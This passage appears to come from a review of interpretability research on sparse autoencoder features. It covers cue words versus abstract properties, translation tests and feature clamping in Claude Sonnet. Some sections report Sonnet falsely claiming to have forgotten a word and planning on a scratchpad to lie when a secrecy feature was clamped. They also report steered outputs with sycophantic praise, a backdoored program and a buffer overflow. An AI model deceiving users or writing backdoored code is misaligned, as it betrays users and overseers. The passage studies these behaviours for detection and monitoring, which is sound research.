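A feature learned only from pictures can also affect what a model writes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on ImageNet photographs, at four upper layers of CLIP's vision encoder and at its final output. They scored each feature by how similar the pictures that activate it are to one another, giving most weight to those that activate it strongly. The best features in the largest dictionaries scored 1.00, while the best of the encoder's original units scored 0.01.

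They then inserted a dictionary near the end of the vision encoder in LLaVA 1.5, gave the model a blank white image and asked for a short love poem. As they raised the activation of a feature for pencils, the poem began to describe the attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned nothing else. In a larger test, they changed 1,000 features one at a time and asked the model to describe the white image in one word. The average similarity between that word and the pictures that most strongly activate the feature rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, mismatched pictures and words scored 0.185, and correctly matched ones scored 0.283.

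This is evidence that the language model can use directions learned from images, but the pencil feature responds only to images. Text enters LLaVA's language model without passing through the vision encoder, so the word "pencil" in a prompt cannot activate the feature. Pach and colleagues measured the consistency of their features only on images, so their results don't include a count of features that respond to both text and images.

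### Drawings made of text

A language model can receive some pictures as text, without a vision encoder. SVG code describes a drawing as a list of shapes with positions and colours, and ASCII art builds a picture from keyboard characters. In an October 2025 update, Anthropic reported features that link such drawings with prose, including one for eyes.

A feature like this has to depend on context. The SVG command for a circle can draw an eye, a wheel or a button, and only the surrounding shapes show which it is. In ASCII art, the letter "o" can be an eye in one place and part of a word in another. A feature that responds to eyes in all three forms can't just be tracking a word or a symbol, unless the drawing's code also contains a name such as "left-eye". A simple way to check whether the feature depends on context would be to delete such names, or to move the circle from the face to the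 bottom of a car.

Drawings written as text, such as SVG files and ASCII art, test a different kind of generalization than photographs do. They occur in ordinary training text, so a text dictionary can learn from them directly. The model must infer the picture from the code or characters, but it doesn't need an adapter to align image representations with text. A feature that responds to a face drawn this way could still be inactive on a photograph of a face.

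### Objects and abstract properties

Even when the right feature responds to a photograph, it may respond in the wrong place. Kravets and colleagues took 380 photographs from COCO, which marks each object with a box, and checked whether the patch that most strongly activated an object's feature lay inside that object's box. In the smaller Gemma model, the patch was inside the box 92.7% of the time with DINOv2, 70.2% with another encoder called I-JEPA and 20.1% with CLIP. With CLIP, a feature for cats was often most active on a patch with no cat in it, probably because CLIP learns to summarise whole pictures. A feature's activity on a patch from CLIP is therefore evidence about the whole photograph rather than that patch.

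The text dictionary is also weak on rare subjects. Kravets and colleagues point out that if it has no feature for something in the picture, a broader one may respond instead. For instance, a photograph of an unusual bird might activate only a feature for birds in general.

Most of this evidence concerns concrete objects. The location test excluded labels that were abstract or too broad, such as one about the structure and layout of buildings, because they do not correspond to a marked object. The label tests allowed abstract matches, but a picture of a dog passed if any of its three strongest features had a label about dogs. A model could therefore do very well on all these tests without any abstract features that respond to pictures.

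Kravets and colleagues tested sadness, sleep and danger, three less concrete properties, in their specially trained models, each on one photograph of a dog. They pushed the patches showing the dog along the text direction for each property, then asked about the dog. The model changed its answers to say that the dog was unhappy, asleep or unsafe to approach. They chose such properties partly because these have no fixed appearance. Danger, for example, may come from an aggressive animal or an unstable building.

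Three examples are too few to establish how well such properties transfer. For two of the questions, the answer also only had to change from yes to no, which a less specific disturbance might have caused. More importantly, the experiment activated the directions artificially. To show that a danger feature spans text and images, researchers would also have to show that it responds to dangerous scenes without intervention and stays inactive on similar but safe scenes.

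None of these studies tested a deceit feature on images. The closest is Sonnet's backdoor feature, which responds to pictures of concealed cameras and recorders, but those objects are fairly recognisable, while a lie usually has no distinctive appearance. For example, a photograph of someone paying with a forged banknote can look exactly like one of someone paying with a real banknote, and then no feature could distinguish the two.

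A fair test would need scenes in which the deceit is visible. One photograph could show a shopkeeper weighing fruit with a thumb pressing on the scale, and another could show the same shopkeeper with the thumb beside it. Researchers would have to keep written clues such as "scam" out of the pictures, since CLIP can recognise words in images. They should measure the feature on the image patches before the model writes anything, because a feature that responds only to text could become active once the model has written that the shopkeeper is cheating.

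## Testing whether a feature tracks a property or only its usual words

Written clues cause the same trouble in text as in pictures, but are much harder to keep out of text. People who write about secrecy tend to use the word "secret", so researchers need inputs that contain either the property or its usual words, but not both.

Researchers need to measure both a feature's specificity (how often the property is present when the feature is active) and its sensitivity (how often the feature is active when the property is present). Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, where they treat a concept as the set of inputs it applies to. A feature "detects" the concept if it is active on every input in the set, and "separates" it if it is also inactive on all other inputs. Sensitivity means little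 without specificity, because a feature that was always active would detect every concept.

### Why top-activating examples mislead

A list of a feature's top-activating examples contains only inputs on which the feature is active, so it cannot show what the feature misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) point out in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* that a feature whose listed examples are all harmful requests may still be inactive on many other harmful requests. The list also leaves out weaker activations, which may not fit the feature's label, as with the Golden Gate Bridge feature.

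Even a random sample of activating texts can mislead if a property and its usual words occur together. Suppose a collection has 1,000 sentences with the word "secret", and 950 of them describe someone hiding something. Another 4,000 sentences describe hiding without using the word. A feature that responds only to the word would have a specificity of 95% for concealment, meaning that 95% of its activating texts would fit that label. Its sensitivity would be only 19%, because it would miss the other 4,000 sentences. A researcher who read only activating texts would probably accept the wrong label.

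*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, rates the evidence for a feature's label as weak if it consists only of selected activating examples. The evidence is moderate if the label also predicts the feature's activity on new texts, both with and without the property. Stronger evidence comes from counterexamples and "hard negatives", which lack the property but closely resemble texts that have it. The label should also distinguish the feature from similar ones.

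### Separating the property from the cue word

In the following invented example, the property is concealment and the cue word is "secret". The four sentences cover every combination of the two.

| | With "secret" | Without "secret" |
|---|---|---|
| Someone conceals something | She kept her new job secret from her parents. | She left home in her old uniform so that her parents would not find out about her new job. |
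| Nobody conceals anything | The secret of good bread is a slow rise. | Good bread needs a slow rise. |

Four imaginary features might have these activations:

| Feature | Job, with "secret" | Job, without "secret" | Bread, with "secret" | Bread, without "secret" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "secret" | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Concealment | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The word "secret" when it means concealment | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
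| A mixture of word and idea | 8 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

All four features respond equally to the first sentence, so a researcher who had only sentences like it could not tell the features apart. For the mixed feature, concealment adds 3 to the activation and the word adds 5, each regardless of whether the other is present. The label "concealment" would be partly right, but it would leave out the word's larger effect.

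The bread sentence with "secret" contains the cue word but does not involve concealment. If a feature is active on it, the feature responds to something other than concealment. If the feature is inactive, the word alone does not activate it, but the feature may still need the word, as the third feature in the table does. Sonnet's feature for "vulnerability" in security contexts probably works the same way.

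The uniform sentence expresses the property without the cue word "secret". A feature that responds to it does not depend on that word, but it may depend on another common phrase, such as "would not find out". Writers who avoid one cue can easily use another instead, so researchers need many sentences that express the property in different ways.

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ only in the property under test. Comparing them rules out explanations based on anything they share, such as subject, length or style, but not explanations based on other effects of the change. Changing "right" to "rihgt" in a program creates a bug, but it also adds a rare string and makes the text less predictable. The code-error feature does not activate on the same misspelling in English, so it is less likely to be responding to surprising text in general.

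Paraphrases test whether a feature depends on exact wording or sentence structure. They are a weak test for features about particular subjects, because a paraphrase of a sentence about a skier will probably still contain "skier". For other properties, a paraphrase can change too much. Someone who tidies up a hesitant answer may also remove the hesitation, and a feature for hesitation should then stop activating. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the general point that a control should hold constant whatever the claim treats as essential. If a feature is claimed to track a particular word, for example, its failure to respond when someone replaces that word is not evidence against the claim.

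### Grading activations against a rubric

To grade the four simple features mentioned earlier, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus about 1,000 activations of each from the dictionaries' training text, along with this scale for how well the feature's description fitted:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole text
- 1: it is related to the text, but only vaguely or not near the highlighted words
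- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted words, or related to the text around them
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted words

Grades were high for strong activations but fell as activations weakened. The feature for transport infrastructure, for instance, activated weakly on instructions about which through-holes to use for particular mechanical parts.

Templeton and colleagues suggest several reasons why weak activations fit a feature's description less well. A feature's strength may reflect the model's confidence that a concept is present, or the feature may respond weakly to related ideas, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does to other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder may also have separated the features imperfectly, overlapping directions may interfere with one another, or the descriptions may be slightly wrong. They are not very worried about the weakest activations,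 because the strongest ones affect the model's behaviour most. They also found that setting very weak activations to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

Commentators have objected that the model may still use a feature's weak activations. Suppose a feature labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" has 100 activations of strength 10, all on the bridge, and 900 of strength 1 on other things. Only 10% of its activations fit the label. Weighted by strength, the figure is 53%, which still leaves nearly half the feature's total activity on other things. A property could also show up as weak activity in many features with unrelated labels, and a monitor that checked only for strong activations would miss it. Removing the weak activations and measuring how much worse the model predicts text would help show how much they matter.

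The rubric is also limited for abstract features because the grader receives only texts that activate the feature. If the invented feature for the word "secret" were labeled "concealment", 95% of its activating texts would fit the label. High grades therefore show that a property is usually present when a feature is active, but not that the feature responds to the property rather than to its usual words.

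### Base rates and false alarms

A feature can do well in a balanced test and still give mostly false alarms in practice if the property is rare. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of buggy snippets and 1% of clean ones, and one snippet in a thousand is buggy. In 100,000 snippets, it is active on 90 of the 100 buggy ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 8% of the snippets it is active on (90 of 1,089) are buggy.

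If $s$ is the feature's sensitivity, $f$ is the share of inputs without the property that activate it, and $p$ is the share of all inputs that have the property, then

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

With $s = 0.9$ and $f = 0.01$, the result depends heavily on how common bugs are:

| Share of snippets with a bug | Specificity |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 90.9% |
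| 1 in 100 | 47.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.3% |

A set of minimal pairs corresponds to the first row, because half of its inputs have the property. A monitor for something rare, such as a model deceiving its user, would be closer to the last row. If one snippet in a thousand is buggy, this feature could be active on only about one clean snippet in 1,100 for half the snippets it flags to be buggy.

Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" for what statisticians call precision, which changes with the base rate. Their grades therefore apply to text like the dictionaries' training data and could be higher or lower elsewhere. In medicine, specificity is the share of healthy people who test negative. By that definition, the feature would have a specificity of 99% in every row.

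### How often features miss

Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure sensitivity rigorously. They found it difficult to produce unbiased text about a concept. A feature may also represent something narrower than its label, in which case it will miss many texts chosen to match the label. They expect both problems to be worse for more abstract features. Their only basic check was the bridge feature's response to translations of a Wikipedia sentence.

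Tian and colleagues avoided the second problem by not using labels. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts on which it was active, had GPT-4.1-mini write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They tested features from a dictionary of about a million for Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most did well, but of the 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (about 6%) were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

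Badly written test texts do not seem to explain these failures. Human raters who did not know where each text came from took 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a feature and compared them with that feature's real examples. They judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. One known cause of misses is that a narrow feature can activate in place of a broad one. For example, a mathematics feature may stay inactive on algebra because an algebra feature is active instead. If the trend continues in larger dictionaries, Sonnet's features may miss more cases than these did.

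Some misses may also be unavoidable for a single feature. In the kind of autoencoder used for Sonnet, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activation vectors. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a feature can match a concept exactly only if a flat boundary separates all the concept's instances from everything else. If other cases surround the instances, the feature must miss some instances or respond to some of the other cases.

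Tian and colleagues' results probably give too favourable a picture of abstract features. They kept only features that were active at least 15 times in two million tokens and that still responded to at least 90% of their own examples after those were cut to about 20 tokens. These filters excluded 79% of features in the million-feature dictionaries. They would probably also exclude a feature that responds to betrayal only when given a paragraph of context.

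Their method also does not distinguish a feature that tracks a property from one that tracks only the property's usual words. In one illustration, the feature's examples and the newly written texts all mention watermelons, so a feature that responded only to the word "watermelon" would get a perfect score.

### Inserting cue words into ordinary text

Research on reasoning provides the strongest evidence that apparently abstract features can depend on particular phrases. Language models often write out intermediate steps before answering, and several studies have found features that are more active on such text than on other text. Written reasoning also contains many stock expressions, such as "wait", "therefore" and "let us consider". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether these features respond to the reasoning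 or to the expressions.

They studied 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. In each, they selected the 100 features whose activation differed most between reasoning text and general web text. They then found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most strongly and inserted a few of them into the web text. They measured how much the feature's activation rose using Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values.

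Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination showed at least a small effect. Two Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model account for fourteen of the combinations, and the results for their 1,400 candidates add up as follows, counting a feature again each time it was selected:

| Effect of the inserted words | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| large, $d$ of 0.8 or more | 614 | 44% |
| medium, $d$ from 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 | 12% |
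| small, $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 | 18% |
| negligible or not statistically reliable | 364 | 26% |

The range of 45% to 90% somewhat overstates the evidence against these features, because it includes small effects and because Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. A feature whose activation rises slightly when "therefore" appears could still respond mainly to reasoning. Large effects are stronger evidence against a feature, but even they do not show that it would fail to activate on reasoning written without its usual words.

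Ma and colleagues therefore tested 248 of the features that the inserted words had not affected. Gemini 3 Pro proposed a hypothesis about what each feature responded to, then tried to write text without reasoning that would activate it. It also paraphrased reasoning texts that had strongly activated the feature, changing their wording and style. A text without reasoning counted as a false positive if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on real reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a miss if the feature's activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search continued for up to ten rounds.

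None of the 248 features qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, a judgment made with high confidence for 236 of them. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given". The features had all passed the first test, so others that have passed only a few hand-made tests, including the code-error feature, may also track only a property's usual words.

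The standard was demanding, however. A model that keeps searching for exceptions may find some for almost any feature, and a few exceptions do not establish an error rate. Running the same search on the Golden Gate Bridge feature would help show how often a good feature fails. The paraphrases are also questionable. "Wait, that can't be right" is both a stock expression and a step in someone's reasoning, so a version rewritten as a smooth proof may have less of the behaviour the feature is supposed to track.

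Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to features found by comparing activations on two kinds of text. They accept that a feature might combine stock phrases with some aspect of reasoning, or that reasoning might be spread over many features. Their Gemma dictionaries had 16,384 features each, far fewer than the Sonnet dictionaries.

### Why sparsity may favour cue words

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why a sparse autoencoder might pick out stock expressions. They write the activation vector for a piece of reasoning as

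$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

Here $\mathbf{v}_1$ is the fixed direction of a cue such as "wait", and $\mathbf{g}$ is everything that varies between pieces of reasoning, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. In this simplified setting, an L1 penalty with weight $\lambda$ reduces the strength along each direction by $\lambda/2$ and sets any strength below $\lambda/2$ to zero.

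With the invented values $a = 3$, $b = 3$, $k - 1 = 100$ and $\lambda = 2$, the cue has a strength of 3 along one direction, which the penalty reduces to 2. The varied part of the original vector is about as long as the cue part, but its typical strength along any one of its 100 directions is only 0.3, so the penalty would make the autoencoder retain the cue and lose nearly all of the varied part. By their theorem, less than 0.1% of the varied part's squared length survives on average.

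The calculation shows how this failure could happen, but its result depends largely on its assumptions. It assumes that the varied part averages to zero, so the cue is the only direction common to all reasoning, and no single feature could track reasoning without the cue. If real examples of reasoning also share another direction, an autoencoder could learn a feature for it. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as proof that real dictionaries behave this way.

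### Dictionaries for untrained models

Automatic labels can score well even when the underlying model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder, then scored each label by using it to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the feature.

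In many settings, the random models' features scored about as well as the trained models'. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's vector in a trained model with random noise, using new noise every time the token occurred. The label scores then fell to around chance.

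The control suggests that the random models did so well because of features for individual words. A random network still receives the same vector each time a word occurs, and its layers may preserve enough of that vector for an autoencoder to learn such a feature. The labelling model can describe the feature correctly even though the network has learned nothing about the word's meaning. A dictionary can therefore have a high average score even if most of its features are lexical.

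Heap and colleagues did find that features in trained and random models differed in how many tokens activated them. They measured this with entropy, which is low when a feature's activity is concentrated on one token and high when it is spread over many. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, while features in the random models tended to keep activating on only one or a few tokens. Entropy does not measure abstraction directly, since a feature for an arbitrary list of words would also have high entropy. But the difference fits the view that abstract features result from training, and Heap and colleagues do not claim that dictionaries for trained models contain nothing more than those for random ones.

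### Translation

Translation changes almost every word but preserves the meaning, so it can rule out explanations based on one language's vocabulary. It provides some of the best evidence that models have abstract features. In 2025, Anthropic reported that asking Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages activated the same core features for smallness and oppositeness. These features came from a transcoder rather than a sparse autoencoder. English, French and Chinese shared many features, mostly in the model's middle layers, and the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model.

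A model can share features across languages without translating everything into English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even when no language dominated the mixture.

As with the bridge's names, a feature shared across languages could still be responding only to a list of equivalent words. A smallness feature could be tested on language and wording together with a translated story about someone who can touch both walls of a bedroom at once, leaving out every word for "small". Names, numbers and punctuation can survive translation and act as cues.

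Karne (2026) examined translation in more detail in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, using 300 sentences and dictionaries for Gemma 3 27B. Serbian is a good test case because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert between them without changing the words. Karne used the Jaccard index to measure how much the active features of two texts overlapped. The index divides the number of features active on both texts by the number active on at least one.

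The features activated by an English sentence and by a reworded Russian version had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated sentences. If each sentence activated 15 features, the English and Russian sentences would share about eight, and unrelated sentences three or four. Writing the same Serbian sentence in its other alphabet gave an overlap of 0.73, and rewording an English sentence gave 0.63. Many features therefore seem to depend on meaning, though wording, language and script also have an effect.

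Script had a much larger effect in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, in which Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) rewrote languages such as Hindi in Latin letters. The overlap between features for the original and rewritten versions was typically below 0.3. But the researchers had selected features that respond to a particular language, so their result does not apply to features for meaning. Romanized text is also less common than either Serbian script.

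Karne next tested individual labels. The features tested had been active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, and nearly all had labels about subject matter, such as "Olympic athletes". The table gives the percentage of cases in which a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer, out of 62 | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
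|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian sentences about four times as often as on reworded English ones, and about twice as often as on Russian ones. Both comparisons favour English and Russian, because Karne selected the features for their response to those languages. Karne also recorded activations only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature that was active earlier in a Serbian sentence would count as a miss. Comparing Serbian in its two alphabets avoids the selection problem. In the deepest layer tested, features failed to activate on Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as on Latin script. Karne suggests this is because Serbian Cyrillic is rarer in training data.

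A label such as "deception" could therefore be accurate in English and much less reliable in another language, and a researcher could not tell this from the label alone. Karne notes that when the expected feature does not respond, a more general one may sometimes do so, so the model has not necessarily lost the meaning.

Karne's features also survived rewording in English far better than the reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested, partly because Karne used ordinary paraphrases, while Ma and colleagues searched for ones that would stop a feature from activating. The subject matter probably contributed too. A reworded sentence about Olympic athletes usually still mentions athletes or a sport, while reasoning can continue without its stock expressions. Deception and inner conflict are more like reasoning in this respect, so good results for features about concrete subjects are weak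 evidence that features for deception or inner conflict would pass the same tests.

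## What happens when a feature is forced on or off

The tests so far measure which inputs activate a feature. They cannot show whether the feature affects what the model writes, since a feature might respond to every bug in a program without any later layer using it. To find out, Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Sonnet. They fixed one feature at a chosen value while the model ran and compared the output with its normal output.

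### How clamping works

A sparse autoencoder is not part of the model it describes, so researchers have to insert it while the model is running. Templeton and colleagues did this at Sonnet's middle layer, in four steps:

1. They ran the autoencoder on a token's activation vector to get the feature activations and the reconstruction.
2. They subtracted the reconstruction from the original vector, which left the error, the part that the features do not describe.
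3. They changed the activation of one feature, rebuilt the vector from the features and added the error back unchanged.
4. They passed the result to the model's remaining layers.

The researchers repeated this at every token, including those in the prompt. Keeping the reconstruction error matters because Sonnet's reconstructions leave out up to 35% of the variance, and discarding that part might have changed the output for reasons unrelated to the feature.

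The procedure reduces to a simple sum. Let $a_i$ be the activation of feature $i$, $\mathbf{d}_i$ its direction scaled to length 1, $\mathbf{b}$ the decoder's constant vector and $\mathbf{e}$ the error. The original vector is then

$$\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_j a_j \mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{e}$$

Clamping feature $i$ at the value $c$ replaces $a_i\mathbf{d}_i$ with $c\,\mathbf{d}_i$ and leaves every other term alone, so the new vector is

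$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + (c - a_i)\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Clamping therefore adds a multiple of one direction to the residual stream. If $c$ equals the feature's current activation, nothing changes. If the feature is off, clamping adds the full $c\,\mathbf{d}_i$. When $c$ is much larger than the feature's normal activations, clamping adds nearly the same vector at every token.

In the invented dictionary from the beginning, feature 1 stood for Python code, with direction $(1, 0, 0)$, and feature 5 stood for a mistake, with direction $(0, -0.6, -0.8)$. Suppose the vector at some token is $(3, -2, -4)$. The encoder gives feature 1 an activation of 3 and feature 5 an activation of 4.4. The reconstruction is $(3, -2.64, -3.52)$, which leaves an error of $(0, 0.64, -0.48)$. Suppose also that the highest activation observed for feature 5 is 10. Templeton and colleagues give their settings as multiples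 of this maximum, so "3×" here means an activation of 30.

| Setting for feature 5 | Amount added along its direction | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.4 | (3, 0.64, −0.48) |
| 3×, or 30 | 25.6 | (3, −17.36, −24.48) |
| −5×, or −50 | −54.4 | (3, 30.64, 39.52) |

Setting the feature to zero leaves the Python part and the error. Setting it to −5× goes far beyond switching the feature off, because the encoder never produces a negative activation. In the example, the new vector also strongly matches features 2 and 3 (directions $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$), which were both off before. A large negative clamp can therefore introduce other concepts as well as suppress the intended one.

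### The code-error feature

Templeton and colleagues tested the code-error feature on a Python session that had no bug. The session defined a function that returned `left + right` and then called `add(1, 2)`, which should have returned 3. When they clamped the feature at 3×, Sonnet instead wrote a traceback, the message Python prints when a program fails.

The traceback located the error in the line `return left + right` and gave the cause as `+` not working on two integers, which is false. It also listed the code's location as a file called `add.py` in a user's Documents folder, although the session was interactive and involved no such file. The feature therefore seems to have signalled only that something had gone wrong, and Sonnet made up the details.

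They then clamped the feature at −5× on the version with the misspelled `rihgt`. Sonnet normally predicted the correct error, that the name `rihgt` is not defined. With the clamp, it predicted 3, the answer the program would have given without the bug.

Both results fit the label "code error", but they also fit a narrower one, "an error message comes next". Forcing a feature with that narrower meaning on would produce a traceback. Forcing it far below zero would make a traceback unlikely and leave 3 as the obvious continuation. The feature was active on `rihgt` before any message appeared, but this also fits the narrower label, because a misspelled variable makes an error message likely.

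A third experiment is harder to explain in this way. Templeton and colleagues added another `>>>`, Python's prompt for a new line of input, to the end of the buggy session. With the feature at −5×, Sonnet rewrote the function with `right` spelled correctly. No error message was due at that point, so the feature affected the code itself.

Sonnet's rewriting of the function could mean that it still had some information about the bug, since programmers usually rewrite a function after noticing a mistake. Or Sonnet may have repeated the function for another reason and used the ordinary spelling because the clamp made a misspelling unlikely. Templeton and colleagues think the result points to a deep connection between the feature and the model's understanding of bugs, but they warn that the rewriting depends on details of the prompt.

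### Insecure code

With the unsafe-code feature at 5×, Sonnet wrote a short C program that copies the text "Hello, World!" and prints the copy. The text has 13 characters, so the copy needs 14 bytes. Without steering, Sonnet's program reserved 14 bytes and released the memory afterwards. The steered program reserved only 13, which causes the buffer overflow described earlier, and never released the memory.

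Failing to release memory matters less than the overflow, because the program ends a moment later and the operating system reclaims the memory. The steered program also left out the line break after the printed text, which has nothing to do with security. These changes could all come from a feature for careless programming. To distinguish carelessness from insecurity, researchers could ask for a program where the two differ, such as a tidy login page that stores passwords unencrypted.

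Clamping the backdoor feature made Sonnet write a program that contained a backdoor and openly named it as one.

The overflow is stronger evidence of abstraction than the names that mention a backdoor. A feature that only promotes the word "backdoor" could produce those names. But the steered program with the overflow has a vulnerability without using any word for one, and a feature that only made the model more likely to write "vulnerability" or "exploit" would not remove the `+ 1` from a memory allocation.

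### Asking Sonnet to forget a word

The inner-conflict feature came up in an experiment that Templeton and colleagues present as a case study in detecting and correcting deception. A user gave Sonnet a word and later asked it to forget that word. Sonnet cannot do this, because the word remains in the conversation and the model's layers can draw on it each time they process a new token. By default, Sonnet nevertheless responded that it had forgotten the word.

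The researchers examined which features were active just before this reply and noticed one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it at 2× before the assistant's final response, Sonnet revealed the word and explained that it could not forget information. Clamping 1M/560566, a feature representing openness and honesty, also produced an accurate answer.

Sonnet produced the word once the researchers changed a single feature, so its false answer was not due to missing information.

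Asking Sonnet to forget a remark is an odd test of deception. People who ask this usually mean that they don't want to hear about the remark again, and "I've forgotten it" is a polite way to agree. Sonnet's default answer is still literally false, but it may be closer to playing along than to trying to mislead. Asking whether the model has really run some tests would give clearer evidence, because no such convention applies.

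The two features also support different conclusions. An honesty feature should make a model more honest, so that result confirms a prediction based on the label. The label "inner conflict" gives no reason to expect that a stronger conflict will lead the model to tell the truth rather than lie hesitantly. One possible explanation is the kind of text that activates the feature, such as "I'm so conflicted about these things" followed by "on the one hand". Writers who begin like that usually go on to a "but". If the feature promotes qualified answers, it may have no special link with honesty, because the natural qualification in this conversation is that the word is still there.

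Setting the inner-conflict feature to zero would be a useful further test. If Sonnet still claimed to have forgotten the word, the feature's natural activity would not be the cause of the false answer. Researchers could also clamp the feature at 2× on questions Sonnet already answers truthfully, to see whether the model adds a "but" to those answers too.

In another experiment, Templeton and colleagues gave Sonnet a scratchpad, where it could write out its reasoning before answering, and clamped the secrecy feature at 5×. On the scratchpad, Sonnet planned to lie to the user and keep a secret.

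This goes beyond the feature's published snippets, which are mostly about discretion. Perhaps Sonnet treated lying as a way to keep a secret from someone asking questions. The scratchpad makes the finding easier to interpret because it contains an explicit plan, whereas a false answer alone could have been a mistake caused by disturbing the model's activations.

### What clamping adds

A feature's label comes from inputs that naturally activate it. Clamping turns the feature on for inputs where it is usually inactive, which provides an independent check of whether the label predicts what the model will do. A wrong label will often fail this check, because an output can change in many ways and only a few would match the prediction.

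When Anthropic announced the study, it concluded that the features are not only correlated with concepts in the input but "also causally shape the model's behavior". The experiments justify this claim for a feature's direction, since adding the direction changed the output. They provide little evidence about whether the feature shapes behaviour at the strengths it normally reaches, because almost all the published results used settings well outside that range.

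The settings for other features in the study show how much the strength varied.

| Feature | Setting | Effect on Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 10× | claimed to be the bridge |
| Transport infrastructure | 5× | mentioned a bridge when it otherwise would not |
| Sycophantic praise | 5× | called a user an unmatched genius for "inventing" a well-known saying |
| Scam emails | 10× | wrote an appeal for $1,000,000 after a request it normally refused |
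| Hatred and slurs | 20× | alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| AI assistant | −2× | described itself as a person |

Several of these effects are mostly changes in the topic of the output. A purely lexical feature for the word "bridge" might also make a model talk about bridges. The addition feature is stronger evidence because clamping it changed the result of a calculation.

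The result for hatred and slurs shows that a clamp doesn't control everything the model writes. Sonnet alternated between abuse and self-criticism, apparently because its training against such language still had an effect. Templeton and colleagues found this unnerving, but they point out that the result does not mean Sonnet would write racist abuse in normal use. Similarly, the secrecy result shows that Sonnet can plan a lie when researchers force the feature on, but not that it does so unprompted.

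### Unnatural strengths and chosen prompts

Templeton and colleagues found that they usually had to set a feature to a value outside the range observed in the dictionary's training data to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed only one feature at a time. In ordinary text, a feature is typically active together with several related ones, which all push the vector in roughly similar directions.

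Suppose five related features each have an activation of 10 when a model processes text about a secret. If their directions were identical, together they would shift the model's activation vector as far as one of them clamped at 50, five times its original value. But their directions differ, so clamping one feature at 50 gives a vector that no ordinary text would produce. The remaining layers may still respond sensibly, but they never received such a vector in training.

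At around 100×, positive or negative, the model usually broke down and could repeat the same token indefinitely. The researchers found effects that matched the labels at strengths between normal activity and breakdown. They typically tried settings from −10× to 10×, and the strength required differed between features. Choosing the setting after looking at the outputs makes an expected effect easier to find. A stricter procedure would choose the setting using one group of prompts and report the results on another.

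Most of the published results also come from single prompts that the researchers chose, and do not include success rates. OpenAI's experiments with the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o, by contrast, measured how often steered answers were misaligned or incoherent. For the unsafe-code feature, researchers could run a comparable experiment by having the model write a few hundred C programs with and without the clamp, then counting how many had a security flaw. The experiment should also include randomly chosen features clamped at the same strength, since any large disturbance might make programs worse.

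Clamping is also hard to interpret because it is normally applied at every token. When the code-error feature is at 3×, it affects Sonnet both while it reads the program and while it predicts the result. The invented traceback could therefore come from misreading correct code as faulty or from a tendency to write error messages. Clamping the feature only on the variable name `right`, where the misspelling would have been, would more closely imitate a real bug. If Sonnet still predicted an error several tokens afterwards, later layers would have to be using the signal from that position.

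### Removing one feature at a time

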